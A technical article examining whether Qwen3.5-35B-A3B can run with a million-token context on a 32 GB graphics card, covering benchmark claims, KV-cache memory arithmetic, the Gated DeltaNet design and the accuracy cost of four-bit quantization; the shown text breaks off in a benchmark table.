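# Running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B Locally with a Million-Token Context

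## The February 2026 release and the million-token claim

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a large language model that the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, released as a free download on 24 February 2026. About a day later, the press reported that it could work with more than a million tokens of text at once on a consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory. That is roughly 750,000 English words, longer than *War and Peace*. This appeals to anyone who wants to give a model a large archive of documents or code without sending the files to another company's servers.

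### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, including both the user's input and its own output.

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training and then uses to compute its answers. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion of them, but it uses a mixture-of-experts design, so only some are active at each step. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains 256 sub-networks, called experts. For every token, the layer selects eight of these and also runs a ninth, shared expert. About 3 billion parameters are therefore active at any step, which is what "A3B" in the name means. The design reduces computation but not storage, because the next token may need experts that the last one skipped.

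VRAM, the memory on a graphics card, usually limits the size of model a person can run at home. Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing numbers with fewer bits, which loses some precision. The weights of a 35-billion-parameter model take up about 70 GB at 16 bits per parameter and about 17.5 GB at four. Quantization can also shrink the KV cache, the data a model keeps on earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text.

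A model has open weights if its developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and customers send it their text and usually pay by the token.

### What Alibaba released

The Qwen3.5 series began on 16 February, when Alibaba (2026) published the weights of its largest open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Simon Willison, in *Qwen3.5* (2026), lists the download at 807 GB, which is too large for nearly every private machine. The medium-sized models followed eight days later, according to Qwen's release log, which OproAI reproduces. Three of them were available to download: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and Qwen3.5-27B, a "dense" model, which uses all 27 billion parameters for every token.

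All three carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. Qwen generally uses this licence for its open-weight models. Alibaba also published a base version of the 35B model, which hasn't had the later training that turns it into an assistant. Researchers and companies use base versions as a starting point for their own training.

The fourth model, Qwen3.5-Flash, is available only as a hosted service. GMT8 Press (2026) relayed Alibaba's description of it as a production version based on the 35B model, with a default context length of one million tokens. Alibaba charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, so a prompt that fills the window costs about ten cents. Flash is evidence that Alibaba is willing to sell the 35B design at that length, but not that the same length fits on a home computer, since Alibaba's servers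 don't have a 32 GB limit.

### The claim and where it comes from

The most complete statement of the claim is in a VentureBeat news report, which said the 35B model "can now exceed a 1 million token context length" on a consumer graphics card with 32 GB of VRAM. Of the other two downloadable models, it said the 27B supports more than 800,000 tokens, without giving a memory size, and the 122B supports more than a million on server cards with 80 GB. VentureBeat attributed the 32 GB figure to "near-lossless accuracy under 4-bit weight and KV cache quantization".

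It is unclear how much of this comes from the Qwen team. VentureBeat credits the team with the general statement that the models stay highly accurate after quantization, but gives the memory figures without attributing them to anyone. It describes no test of its own, so the figures presumably came from Alibaba. BestHub's *How Alibaba’s Qwen3.5 Series Redefines Efficient Large‑Model Design* gives the same three figures in different words, and may have drawn on the same source or taken them from the press. Attributing the figures to Qwen is a fairly safe inference, but the articles omit any conditions the team may have attached to them.

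The model card, the technical description that a developer publishes alongside the weights, is a more reliable source, and its claim is narrower. The card for the 35B model, reproduced in DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B*, gives a context length of 262,144 tokens "natively", extensible to 1,010,000. Native context is the length that a model is built and trained to handle without adjustment. Going beyond it requires a method such as YaRN, which rescales the signals that mark each token's position in the text. "More than a million" can therefore mean at most 1,010,000 tokens, which is within one per cent of the model's stated limit, and nearly three quarters of that window lies beyond the native length.

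Qwen's model card for the 27B model, which includes benchmark scores for all three downloads, gives the same maximum of 1,010,000 tokens. VentureBeat's figure of 800,000 therefore cannot be a limit of the design. It is most likely the context length at which a graphics card, perhaps also one with 32 GB, runs out of memory.

The instructions for very long texts in Qwen's 27B model card give settings for 1,010,000 tokens but don't state how much memory is needed. The example commands for ordinary use spread the model across eight graphics cards with a window of 262,144 tokens. Those are server settings, so they don't contradict a claim about running a compressed copy on one graphics card, but the home setup is far from the one Qwen documents. Qwen recommends a smaller window for users who run out of memory, though preferably one of at least 128,000 tokens, because the model by default writes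 out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

VentureBeat adds a memory size and a compression method to the information in the model card, and describes the compression as "near-lossless". It does not quantify the loss, state the length of text at which the loss was measured, or give a speed. Taken strictly, VentureBeat claims only that the model and its context fit in memory and that quantization in general reduces accuracy very little. A reader could wrongly infer that the model answers questions about a million tokens quickly and well on a gaming PC.

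### Alibaba's benchmark scores

VentureBeat also reported that the new models beat OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, then five months old, on "third-party benchmark tests". The phrase is misleading because, although outside researchers wrote most of the tests, Qwen ran them. VentureBeat credits its chart of the results to Alibaba, and Qwen's notes in the model card describe choices that only the party running the tests could make. Qwen evaluated the models on its own set of problems for CodeForces, a programming contest site, and applied corrections to part of TAU2-Bench, a test of customer-service tasks. Some of the choices favour the competing models. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, Qwen used one fixed prompt for its own model and took the better of two runs for the others.

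The table gives a selection of Qwen's scores, in per cent. A dash means that Qwen published no score.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | University-level questions with images | 75.1 | 67.3 | 68.4 |
| MathVision | Mathematics with images | 83.9 | 71.9 | 71.1 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | Reading documents | 89.3 | 77.0 | 85.8 |
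| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer through its screen | 54.5 | – | 61.4 |
| MMMLU | General knowledge in many languages | 85.2 | 86.2 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 84.2 | 82.8 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 69.2 | 72.0 | – |
| TAU2-Bench | Customer-service tasks with tools | 81.2 | 69.8 | – |
| LongBench v2 | Questions about long texts | 59.0 | 56.8 | – |
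| AA-LCR | Reasoning across long documents | 58.5 | 68.0 | – |

The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is narrower than the headlines suggested. Qwen included Claude's scores only for vision tests, not for programming or any other text-only test. The 35B model beats Claude on all of these vision tests except OSWorld-Verified. Compared with GPT-5 mini, the 35B model is clearly ahead on images and tool use, about level on knowledge and science, and a little behind on software repair. It is almost ten points behind on AA-LCR, one of the two long-context tests, even though long context is its selling point.

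The press misreported some of these numbers. VentureBeat reports that the 35B model beat both rivals on MMMLU, but in Qwen's table that model trails GPT-5 mini by a point and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no score. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 49.4 on terminal coding, but the model card lists that score for Alibaba's 122B model. The card is the better source for individual figures.

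Alibaba's comparison with its own earlier model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, holds up better. The company said the 35B model had overtaken the older one, which has almost seven times as many parameters, and presented this as proof that architecture, data and training matter more than size. In Qwen's table, the 35B model scores higher on most tests, but the older model leads slightly on a few, including AA-LCR (60.0 against 58.5).

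Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, independently tested the 35B model. Design for Online's *Qwen* lists the results. The model scored 81.9 on GPQA Diamond, against the 84.2 that Qwen reported, and 55.3 on long-context reasoning, against 58.5. Gaps of two or three points are common when different people run the same test. The gap is much larger on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, with 44.5 against Qwen's 70.2. That gap probably reflects different settings, such as whether the model reasoned at length before answering, and is a reason not to rely on any single published score. The independent score was higher in one case, the customer-service test, at 86.3 against Qwen's 81.2.

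Qwen's table gives no separate scores for a four-bit copy of the model. In most of Qwen's web search tests, the software around the model deleted older search results once they reached a set length, which kept the total within a window of about 256,000 tokens. These benchmarks do not cover running the four-bit model with a million-token context.

### The models that followed

Alibaba released a successor to the February model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 16 April 2026. Alibaba Cloud offered it as open weights and as a hosted service called qwen3.6-flash. It has the same size and layer layout as its predecessor, and a copy of its model card on Hugging Face lists the same context lengths, 262,144 tokens natively and 1,010,000 with extension. Its memory needs at a given context length should therefore be the same as the February model's.

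Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model, came out in August. Developers called it the king of its size class, according to *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), which the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 published when the model's successor came out. On 16 November, Alibaba announced Qwen4-Max, a flagship with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised that smaller open models would follow.

The first of these was Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026 under the same Apache 2.0 licence. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local deployment, coding and extended tasks. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 25 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's combined score for each model. 智东西 reported that this was five points above Qwen3.8-27B and the highest score of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters.

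For long inputs, the main change is a native context of a million tokens. *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed copies of open models, lists the length as 1,048,576 tokens, exactly four times the native context of the February model. Users no longer need to rescale position signals to reach that length.

The other change is that Qwen4 keeps some of what it has learned in a lookup table. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, explains that the table holds 20.5 billion parameters on top of the 35 billion in the model's name. In Kellogg's example, the model is reading "New York City". At "City", it takes the last two tokens and the last three, and turns each group into eight addresses in the table. It fetches the sixteen rows at those addresses, each with 128 numbers, and joins them into one list of 2,048 numbers that feeds into its second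 layer. A module that drafts several tokens ahead adds another 2 billion parameters, which brings the total to roughly the 57 billion shown on Qwen's download page.

The table would take up about 41 GB at 16 bits, more than a 32 GB graphics card can hold. It can sit in ordinary memory or even on a solid-state disk, because the model needs only about 4 KB of it per token. The addresses depend only on the text, so the software can work them out in advance and fetch the rows. The best evidence of what such a table holds comes from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, which published the idea under the name Engram. Kellogg calculates that when DeepSeek switched off the table in its own trained model, scores fell by 56 to 71 per cent on factual recall but by only 7 to 19 per cent on reading comprehension. If Qwen4 behaves the same way, the disk supplies mostly facts, and understanding a long document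 depends mostly on the part of the model on the graphics card.

With the table on disk, Unsloth's four-bit versions of Qwen4-35B-A3B need between 20.5 and 24.7 GB for the weights. On a 32 GB card that leaves roughly 7 to 11 GB for everything else, including the KV cache.

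## Why a million tokens can fit in 32 GB of graphics memory

VentureBeat's 32 GB figure is about memory capacity, and anyone can check it using the model dimensions Qwen has published. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B uses graphics memory for four things: the weights, the KV cache, a fixed-size memory that most of the layers use instead of a cache, and working buffers for intermediate results. Whether a million tokens fit depends mostly on the KV cache, because it grows with every token.

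A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes, and a gibibyte (GiB) is 2³⁰ bytes, or 1.074 GB. Card makers label memory in GB but build it in binary units. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer card sold as 32 GB, has 32,607 MiB of memory visible to software, according to *Running Qwen 35B MoE at 450k Context on a Single 32GB GPU*. That is 31.8 GiB, or 34.2 GB, about 2 GB more than the label suggests.

### Forty layers in groups of four

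The model has 40 layers in ten identical groups. Each group has three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer, for a total of 30 Gated DeltaNet layers and 10 full-attention layers. A set of experts follows each layer.

In a full-attention layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more its value counts in the result. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache must keep an exact entry for every token because a later query may match any key.

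### How Gated DeltaNet keeps its memory small

A Gated DeltaNet layer has no such list. It keeps square tables of numbers, and each new token changes the numbers in them. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced the design. For one table S, and a token with key k, value v and query q, the update has five steps:

1. Fade the old contents by multiplying S by α, a number between 0 and 1.
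2. Read what the table now holds under the new key: r = S k.
3. Compare that with the new value, and take a fraction β of the difference: d = β (v − r).
4. Add the correction to the table: S becomes S + d kᵀ.
5. Compute the layer's output with the query: o = S q.

Written as one line, the rule is

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and t counts the tokens. The code published for Qwen's model follows the same order. The model computes α and β afresh for each token, so it can clear a table almost completely by setting α near 0, or leave everything except one entry alone by setting α near 1.

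Suppose that one number stored under a key is 4, the new token's value for it is 10, α is 1 and β is 0.5. The difference is 6, so the correction is 3 and the table now returns 7 for that key. This assumes that keys have length one, which the model ensures by rescaling them. The layer writes only the correction, which is the "delta" in its name, whereas Mamba-2, an older type of layer, would add the new value to the old one.

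Step 4 keeps the state the same size. The vectors d and k each have 128 numbers, so d kᵀ is a 128 × 128 table, the same size as S. Adding it to S changes the numbers in S but not its dimensions, no matter how many tokens came before. *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 32 tables in each DeltaNet layer of Qwen3-Next take up 2 MiB at 32 bits per number. Qwen3-Next is an earlier Qwen model whose DeltaNet layers have the same dimensions, so 30 layers take up 60 MiB, or 0.06 GB. The layers also keep a few recent tokens for a short filtering step, described in *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026), but these take up a much smaller amount of memory, which is also fixed.

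At 1,010,000 tokens, a single full-attention layer needs about 2.1 GB for its 16-bit cache, nearly a thousand times as much memory as a DeltaNet layer uses. Below 1,024 tokens, the DeltaNet layer uses more memory.

The drawback is that a table with 128 columns has room for at most 128 fully independent keys, and after that new entries start to blur old ones. Yang and colleagues tested this by hiding a number in filler text. Their Gated DeltaNet model, with 1.3 billion parameters and no full attention, found the number 99.8 per cent of the time in 2,000 tokens but only 29.6 per cent of the time in 8,000. Mamba-2 did worse, at 17 per cent for the longer length. This weakness is presumably why Qwen kept full attention in every fourth layer, and those ten layers account for nearly all the memory that a long text needs.

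### The size of the KV cache

The cache formula is a plain multiplication:

bytes per token = full-attention layers × 2 × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A head is one of several comparisons that a layer runs side by side, and the head dimension is the length of each head's key and value lists. Each full-attention layer in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 16 query heads, but they share two sets of keys and values, so the layer has only two KV heads. This sharing alone makes the cache an eighth of the size it would be if every query head had its own set.

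With a head dimension of 256, the model stores 10 × 2 × 2 × 256 = 10,240 numbers per token. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take 20,480 bytes, which matches the figure in *The KV-Cache of Small MoEs* (Marie, 2026). A context of 1,010,000 tokens therefore takes 20.7 GB (19.3 GiB).

Compression shrinks the cache, but a four-bit format uses slightly more than four bits per number. llama.cpp, a free program for running models at home, stores numbers in blocks of 32 and gives each block a 16-bit scale factor, so its four-bit cache format uses (32 × 4 + 16) / 32 = 4.5 bits per number and its eight-bit format uses 8.5. The full cache then takes 11.0 GB (10.2 GiB) at eight bits and 5.8 GB (5.4 GiB) at four. According to wal.sh's *Qwen3.6 and the KV Cache Constraint* (2026), a newer three-bit format called TurboQuant has the same kind of overhead and uses 3.5 bits per number, which would reduce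 the cache to 4.5 GB.

### Adding the weights

The Keras documentation page *Qwen3_5MoeBackbone model* gives the model's parameter count as 35.11 billion. Q4_K, a common four-bit format, uses 4.5 bits per weight, so a copy stored entirely in that format would take 19.7 GB (18.4 GiB).

Real files come close to this, but most are a little larger because their makers store the parts most sensitive to rounding with more bits. Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* lists four-bit files from several makers. Unsloth's Q4_K_M file is 18.5 GiB (19.9 GB), and another maker's version is 19.8 GiB (21.2 GB). Unsloth's Q4_K_XL file grew from 19.2 GiB to 20.7 GiB (22.2 GB) on 5 March, when the company revised its method to reduce the worst errors. The page labels these sizes "GB", but they are almost certainly GiB, because AesSedai's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B GGUF* gives sizes in GiB for four of the same files, and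 each is exactly 0.83 larger than the figure in Unsloth's list. That difference is about the size of the token-drafting module that AesSedai later added to all of them. With the module, AesSedai's Q4_K_M file is 21.5 GiB (23.0 GB).

The table adds up the graphics memory needed for 1,010,000 tokens on an RTX 5090, in GB. It uses Unsloth's revised Q4_K_XL file, which is relatively large. The 0.8 GB for working buffers and the operating system is an estimate from *Running Qwen 35B MoE at 450k Context on a Single 32GB GPU*.

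| | 16-bit cache | 8-bit cache | 4-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| KV cache | 20.7 | 11.0 | 5.8 |
| DeltaNet state | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Buffers and system | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 43.8 | 34.1 | 28.9 |
| Left of 34.2 GB | −9.6 | 0.1 | 5.3 |

With a four-bit cache, the model and a million tokens of context fit in 32 GB with about 5 GB to spare. That leaves room for the part of the model that processes images, which takes another 0.9 GB. Users who work only with text can leave it out.

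With this file, an eight-bit cache leaves only 0.1 GB free, which a web browser could use up. Unsloth's smaller Q4_K_M file leaves about 2.5 GB, so whether an eight-bit cache fits in practice depends on which four-bit copy the user downloads.

A million-token cache at 16 bits doesn't fit in memory with any of these files. Memory runs out at about 540,000 tokens. That is about twice the model's native context of 262,144 tokens, so a 32 GB card can hold the full native context without cache compression.

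Users of a "four-bit" model have to turn on KV cache compression separately, and doing so also reduces accuracy. For example, AxionML publishes a four-bit copy with about 20 GB of weights and states that its KV cache is not quantized. At 1,010,000 tokens, that copy would need more than 40 GB.

### The same sum for other models

The formula can also be used to check VentureBeat's figure of 800,000 tokens for the dense 27B model, though VentureBeat gave no memory size. Qwen's model card shows that this model has 64 layers in the same pattern, so 16 of them use full attention, and each of those has four KV heads instead of two. The formula gives 32,768 numbers per token, 3.2 times as many as for the 35B model, so the 27B model needs much more memory for a long text even though it has fewer parameters.

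The table compares the cache at 1,010,000 tokens for three models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a similar mixture-of-experts model from Qwen's previous generation, uses full attention in every layer.

| Model | Full-attention layers | KV heads × dimension | Bytes per token at 16 bits | 16-bit cache | 8-bit cache | 4-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10 | 2 × 256 | 20,480 | 20.7 GB | 11.0 GB | 5.8 GB |
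| Qwen3.5-27B | 16 | 4 × 256 | 65,536 | 66.2 GB | 35.2 GB | 18.6 GB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 4 × 128 | 98,304 | 99.3 GB | 52.7 GB | 27.9 GB |

The 27B model's four-bit weights take about 17 GB. After the DeltaNet state and the same 0.8 GB of overhead, an RTX 5090 has room for about 880,000 tokens with a four-bit cache, or 830,000 with the image part loaded, so the full 1,010,000 don't fit. The 800,000 figure is therefore about right for a 32 GB card, but only with a four-bit cache, because an eight-bit cache would lower the limit to below 500,000.

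The same calculation gives VentureBeat's third figure, more than a million tokens for the 122B model on an 80 GB server card. Unsloth says that model needs 70 GB of memory with four-bit weights, and a four-bit cache for its 12 full-attention layers would add 7 GB. Since this method reproduces all three figures, whoever produced them probably used it or ran tests that agreed with it.

The older Qwen3-30B-A3B, which lacks the hybrid design, stores 4.8 times as much per token because it has 48 full-attention layers instead of 10. Its key-value heads don't add to the difference, since there are twice as many but each is half as long. Even with a four-bit cache, the older model would need about 28 GB for a million tokens, on top of about 17 GB for its weights.

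Marie calculates that GLM-4.7-Flash, which stores a compressed summary of its keys and values in every layer, needs 54,144 bytes per token, while Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, which has six attention layers, needs only 6,144. Qwen's model uses much less memory per token than is usual for its size, but it doesn't use the least.

### Checking the sums against measurements

Hardware Corner, a site that tests computers for running models locally, measured graphics memory use at ten context lengths. The table shows the results for five of those lengths, using the site's GB label, and compares the total increase in memory use with the formula. The site appears to have run both sets of four-bit weights with a 16-bit cache.

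| Context (tokens) | 35B, 4-bit weights | 35B, 8-bit weights and cache | 27B, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 19 | 39 | 16 |
| 32K | 20 | 40 | 18 |
| 65K | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 131K | 22 | 42 | 24 |
| 262K | 25 | 43 | 33 |
| Rise, measured | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| Rise, by the formula | 5.3 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

The site rounds to whole gigabytes, so the difference between two readings can be off by almost 1 GB. Within that margin, the readings for both models with a 16-bit cache match the formula. The 27B model is the better test because its cache is much larger.

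The eight-bit column rises slightly more than it should, probably because the software unpacks the compressed cache to 16 bits, one layer at a time, before using it. At 1,010,000 tokens, one unpacked layer would take 2.1 GB. A four-bit cache would still fit on the RTX 5090 with 3 GB to spare, but an eight-bit cache would fit only with one of the smaller weight files.

A less precise measurement, from a user cited by wal.sh, showed memory use rising by about 800 MB when the window grew from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens. The formula gives an increase of 1.26 GB with a 16-bit cache and 0.67 GB with an 8-bit cache, so the user had probably compressed the cache to eight bits.

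Two measurements go beyond the native context, both for the successor Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose cache is the same size. In one, a model page hosted by FriendliAI reports that an eight-bit copy spread over four AMD graphics cards had room for 1,183,035 tokens in 5.72 GiB of cache per card. The model has two KV heads, so each of the four cards must hold a full copy of one head's cache. At one byte per number, the formula gives 5.64 GiB per card, within two per cent of the reported figure. This confirms the formula for a cache of more than a million tokens, although the setup shared that space between several requests and capped each one at 524,288 tokens.

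The other reading comes from a single RTX 5090. *Running Qwen 35B MoE at 450k Context on a Single 32GB GPU* describes a working setup with a 450,000-token window, 28.5 GB of six-bit weights and a three-bit cache, which takes 2.0 GB by the formula. Extending the window to 1,010,000 tokens would add 2.5 GB to the cache, while switching to Unsloth's four-bit weights would free more than 6 GB. In terms of memory, the advertised setup is therefore only a small step from this one.

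Other software can need far more memory. Joshua8 AI's *Running Qwen3.5-35B on an RTX 5090 with vLLM* used vLLM, a program designed for servers, with four-bit weights and an eight-bit cache, and only about 92,000 tokens fit. That many tokens take up less than 1 GB by the formula, so the weights and vLLM itself must have filled nearly all the rest. Server programs reserve memory for simultaneous requests and large batches of input, sometimes wastefully. SemiAnalysis' *Recurrent state* reports that packing the DeltaNet states more tightly freed about 76 GiB on a server running the largest Qwen3.5 model.

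vLLM also happens to confirm the size of the DeltaNet state. It hands out memory in equal blocks that must hold either a stretch of KV cache or one layer's DeltaNet state, and for this model it insists on blocks of 2,096 tokens. At eight bits, one layer's cache for 2,096 tokens is 2,146,304 bytes. That is 2 MiB for the tables plus 48 KiB, about what the layer's short filtering step should need.

On Apple computers, the processor and the graphics unit share one pool of memory, so a machine with 64 GB can give the model much more than a 32 GB card can. The user-submitted results in oMLX's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-oQ4e* come from such a machine, which has an M1 Ultra chip and ran the model with four-bit weights. Peak memory use was 20.4 GB at 1,000 tokens, 27.8 GB at 128,000 and 30.7 GB at 195,000.

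That is a rise of 10.3 GB, compared with the 4.0 GB the formula gives for a 16-bit cache. The excess is probably temporary. Peak memory is the highest usage at any point in a run, and it tends to occur while the model reads the input in large pieces and compares each piece with everything before it. Some programs also briefly hold two copies of the cache when they enlarge it. The card still needs enough memory for that peak. If the trend continued, a million tokens would take roughly 65 to 75 GB on this software, more than the whole machine has.

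### Moving experts to ordinary memory

The weights take up the most memory, and nearly all of them belong to experts that are idle at any given moment. According to calculations on the FriendliAI page, the experts the model chooses among take up 60 GiB at 16 bits, or 95.8 per cent of the weights in the layers. Each token uses eight of these experts per layer, which together take up only 1.88 GiB.

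Loading only those eight would save a lot of memory, but the choice changes from token to token, and fetching experts from elsewhere each time would be slow. *Benchmarking Qwen 3.6 35B MoE (3B active) on an RTX 3090* (2026) explains that prompts make this problem worse because the model processes their tokens together. A prompt of six tokens can use up to 48 experts per layer, and a prompt of several thousand will use nearly all of them. Every expert therefore has to stay in memory that can be accessed quickly.

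llama.cpp can keep the experts of some layers in ordinary memory (RAM) and run them on the main processor, while attention and DeltaNet, which every token needs in full, stay on the graphics card. Each layer's experts have about 805 million parameters, so at 4.5 bits per parameter, moving one layer's experts to RAM frees about 0.45 GB of graphics memory.

The RTX 3090 test is consistent with this. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at four bits entirely on the 24 GB card, the window could reach 89,600 tokens. Moving the experts of 10 of the 40 layers off the card made room for the full 262,144, but slowed generation by about a third. By the formula, the longer window needed 3.5 GB more and the move freed 4.5 GB. With a different build of llama.cpp, the same card could fit only about 50,000 tokens before any experts were moved, and the full window required moving the experts of 12 layers. Hardware Corner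 also reached 262K tokens on a 24 GB card, using llama.cpp's option to fit the model automatically.

People with less memory can also shrink the weights further. *Qwen 3.6 35B on RTX 5060 Ti* describes fitting the full native window on a 16 GB card with about three bits per weight, helped by a newer version of llama.cpp that allocates memory more efficiently.

At a million tokens, an RTX 5090 with an uncompressed 16-bit cache is 9.6 GB short, so the experts of about 22 layers would have to move to the computer's ordinary memory. A 24 GB card with a four-bit cache is about 3 GB short, so the experts of about seven layers would have to move. A million tokens can therefore fit with less than 32 GB of graphics memory if the computer has enough ordinary memory and the user accepts slower answers.

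## What four-bit compression costs in accuracy

VentureBeat's phrase "near-lossless accuracy" described four-bit compression of both the weights and the KV cache. Each adds its own errors, and most testers have measured them separately. Compressing the weights has reduced accuracy less than compressing the cache.

### Rounding a block of numbers

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, and a four-bit number only 16. Quantization software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale. For each weight, it stores only the nearest of 16 or fewer levels. When the model runs, the software multiplies each level by its block's scale to approximate the original weight.

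AxionML publishes a copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in NVFP4, a four-bit format for Nvidia's recent graphics cards. The format's values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Every sixteen weights share one eight-bit scale, which adds half a bit per weight.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.75. To place it on the top level, 6, the software sets the scale to 0.75 / 6 = 0.125. Six of the block's numbers then come out as follows:

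| Original | Divided by 0.125 | Nearest level | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6.00 | 6 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 4.96 | 4 | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| −0.40 | −3.20 | −3 | −0.375 | +0.025 |
| 0.22 | 1.76 | 2 | 0.25 | +0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.125 | +0.025 |
| −0.05 | −0.40 | −0.5 | −0.0625 | −0.0125 |

The 0.62 has the largest error because there is no level between 4 and 6. To reduce such errors, AxionML describes trying a second scale that places the largest number on 4 and keeping whichever scale produces less error. Here the second scale is 0.1875, which restores 0.62 as 0.5625 and reduces the sum of the squared errors from 0.0167 to 0.0069.

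One unusually large number can make the other numbers in its block less accurate. If this block also contained 3.0, the scale would rise to 0.5, and both 0.10 and −0.05 would round to zero. Small blocks limit the damage because an outlier affects only the numbers that share its scale.

MXFP4, a related format, has the same levels as NVFP4, but each scale is shared by 32 weights and must be a power of two. If the largest weight in a block is 0.9, the ideal scale is 0.15. The nearest scales MXFP4 can use are 0.125, which reduces the largest weight to 0.75, and 0.25, which leaves the top level unused and makes every step coarser. NVFP4 can use 0.15625, which is closer to the ideal. Q4_K, the usual four-bit format in llama.cpp, has 16 evenly spaced levels and gives each block of 32 weights an offset as well as a scale.

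### Why some layers get more bits

Rounding does more harm in some parts of the model than in others. Unsloth tried 121 combinations of bit widths on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and found that two of the three weight tables in each expert tolerate three bits fairly well. The third is slightly more sensitive, the attention weights are much more sensitive, and the table that produces each DeltaNet layer's output is the most sensitive. Compressing that output table to two bits does great damage and saves almost no space.

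The experts hold nearly all the weights, so a file maker can compress them heavily and keep the rest at higher precision. In AesSedai's Q4_K_M file, two of the three expert tables use a four-bit format, the third uses a five-bit format, and everything else uses eight bits. The file averages 5.19 bits per weight, so "four-bit" is a loose description.

To guide the rounding within each table, the maker runs the original model on sample text, called calibration data, and records how large the inputs to each weight tend to be. llama.cpp users call this record an importance matrix, or imatrix. An error in a weight that multiplies large inputs does more harm, so the software chooses scales that keep those weights accurate at the expense of the others. Unsloth found that using an imatrix helped at every bit width, and most at the lowest.

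The choice of sample text also matters. Unsloth says that most makers calibrate on short, Wikipedia-like passages and that most testers then measure the files on Wikipedia text in 512-token windows, which makes files calibrated that way look better than they are. Unsloth calibrates on long chats and tool calls instead. It has an interest in this argument because its own files sometimes look worse on the usual test.

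### Two measures of damage

The obvious test is to run the original and compressed models on the same benchmark and compare their scores. A small drop in score can look trivial when the original makes few mistakes, so Marie's *Summary of Qwen3.5 GGUF Evaluations + My Evaluation Method* (2026) measures the relative increase in errors. If accuracy falls from 90 to 85 per cent, errors rise from 10 to 15 per 100 questions, an increase of 50 per cent. Marie regards changes of up to about 10 per cent in either direction as noise in tests of up to 1,000 questions.

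Some of that noise doesn't come from compression. In *JET*, Ding (2026) ran a four-bit copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B twice on an RTX 4090, using two software interfaces to the card. The model's answers differed on 328 of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, but the number of correct answers differed by only six. Two runs can therefore score almost the same while disagreeing on many questions, and a few changed answers don't prove that compression caused them.

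The other measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the models before they commit to an answer. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the original gives token i the probability Pᵢ and the compressed model gives it Qᵢ, the divergence at that position is

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Testers usually report the average over many positions. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and the compressed model gives them 63, 27 and 10. The divergence is then 0.7 ln(0.70/0.63) + 0.2 ln(0.20/0.27) + 0 = 0.0137, which is also the average Unsloth measured for one of its four-bit files.

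An average of 0.0137 could also come from 999 tokens with zero divergence and one with a divergence of 13.7. Each token the model writes depends on the ones before it, so one wrong digit or variable name can ruin a long calculation or program. For this reason Unsloth also reports the 99.9th percentile, which one token in a thousand exceeds, and the maximum. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* adds top-1 agreement, the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first.

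### Benchmark tests of the weights

AxionML published the fullest comparison for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The table gives a selection, in per cent. The last column applies Marie's method to AxionML's figures.

| Benchmark | Original | NVFP4 | Change in points | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 85.3 | 84.0 | −1.3 | 9% |
| MMLU-Redux | 93.3 | 91.4 | −1.9 | 28% |
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 90.2 | 87.9 | −2.3 | 23% |
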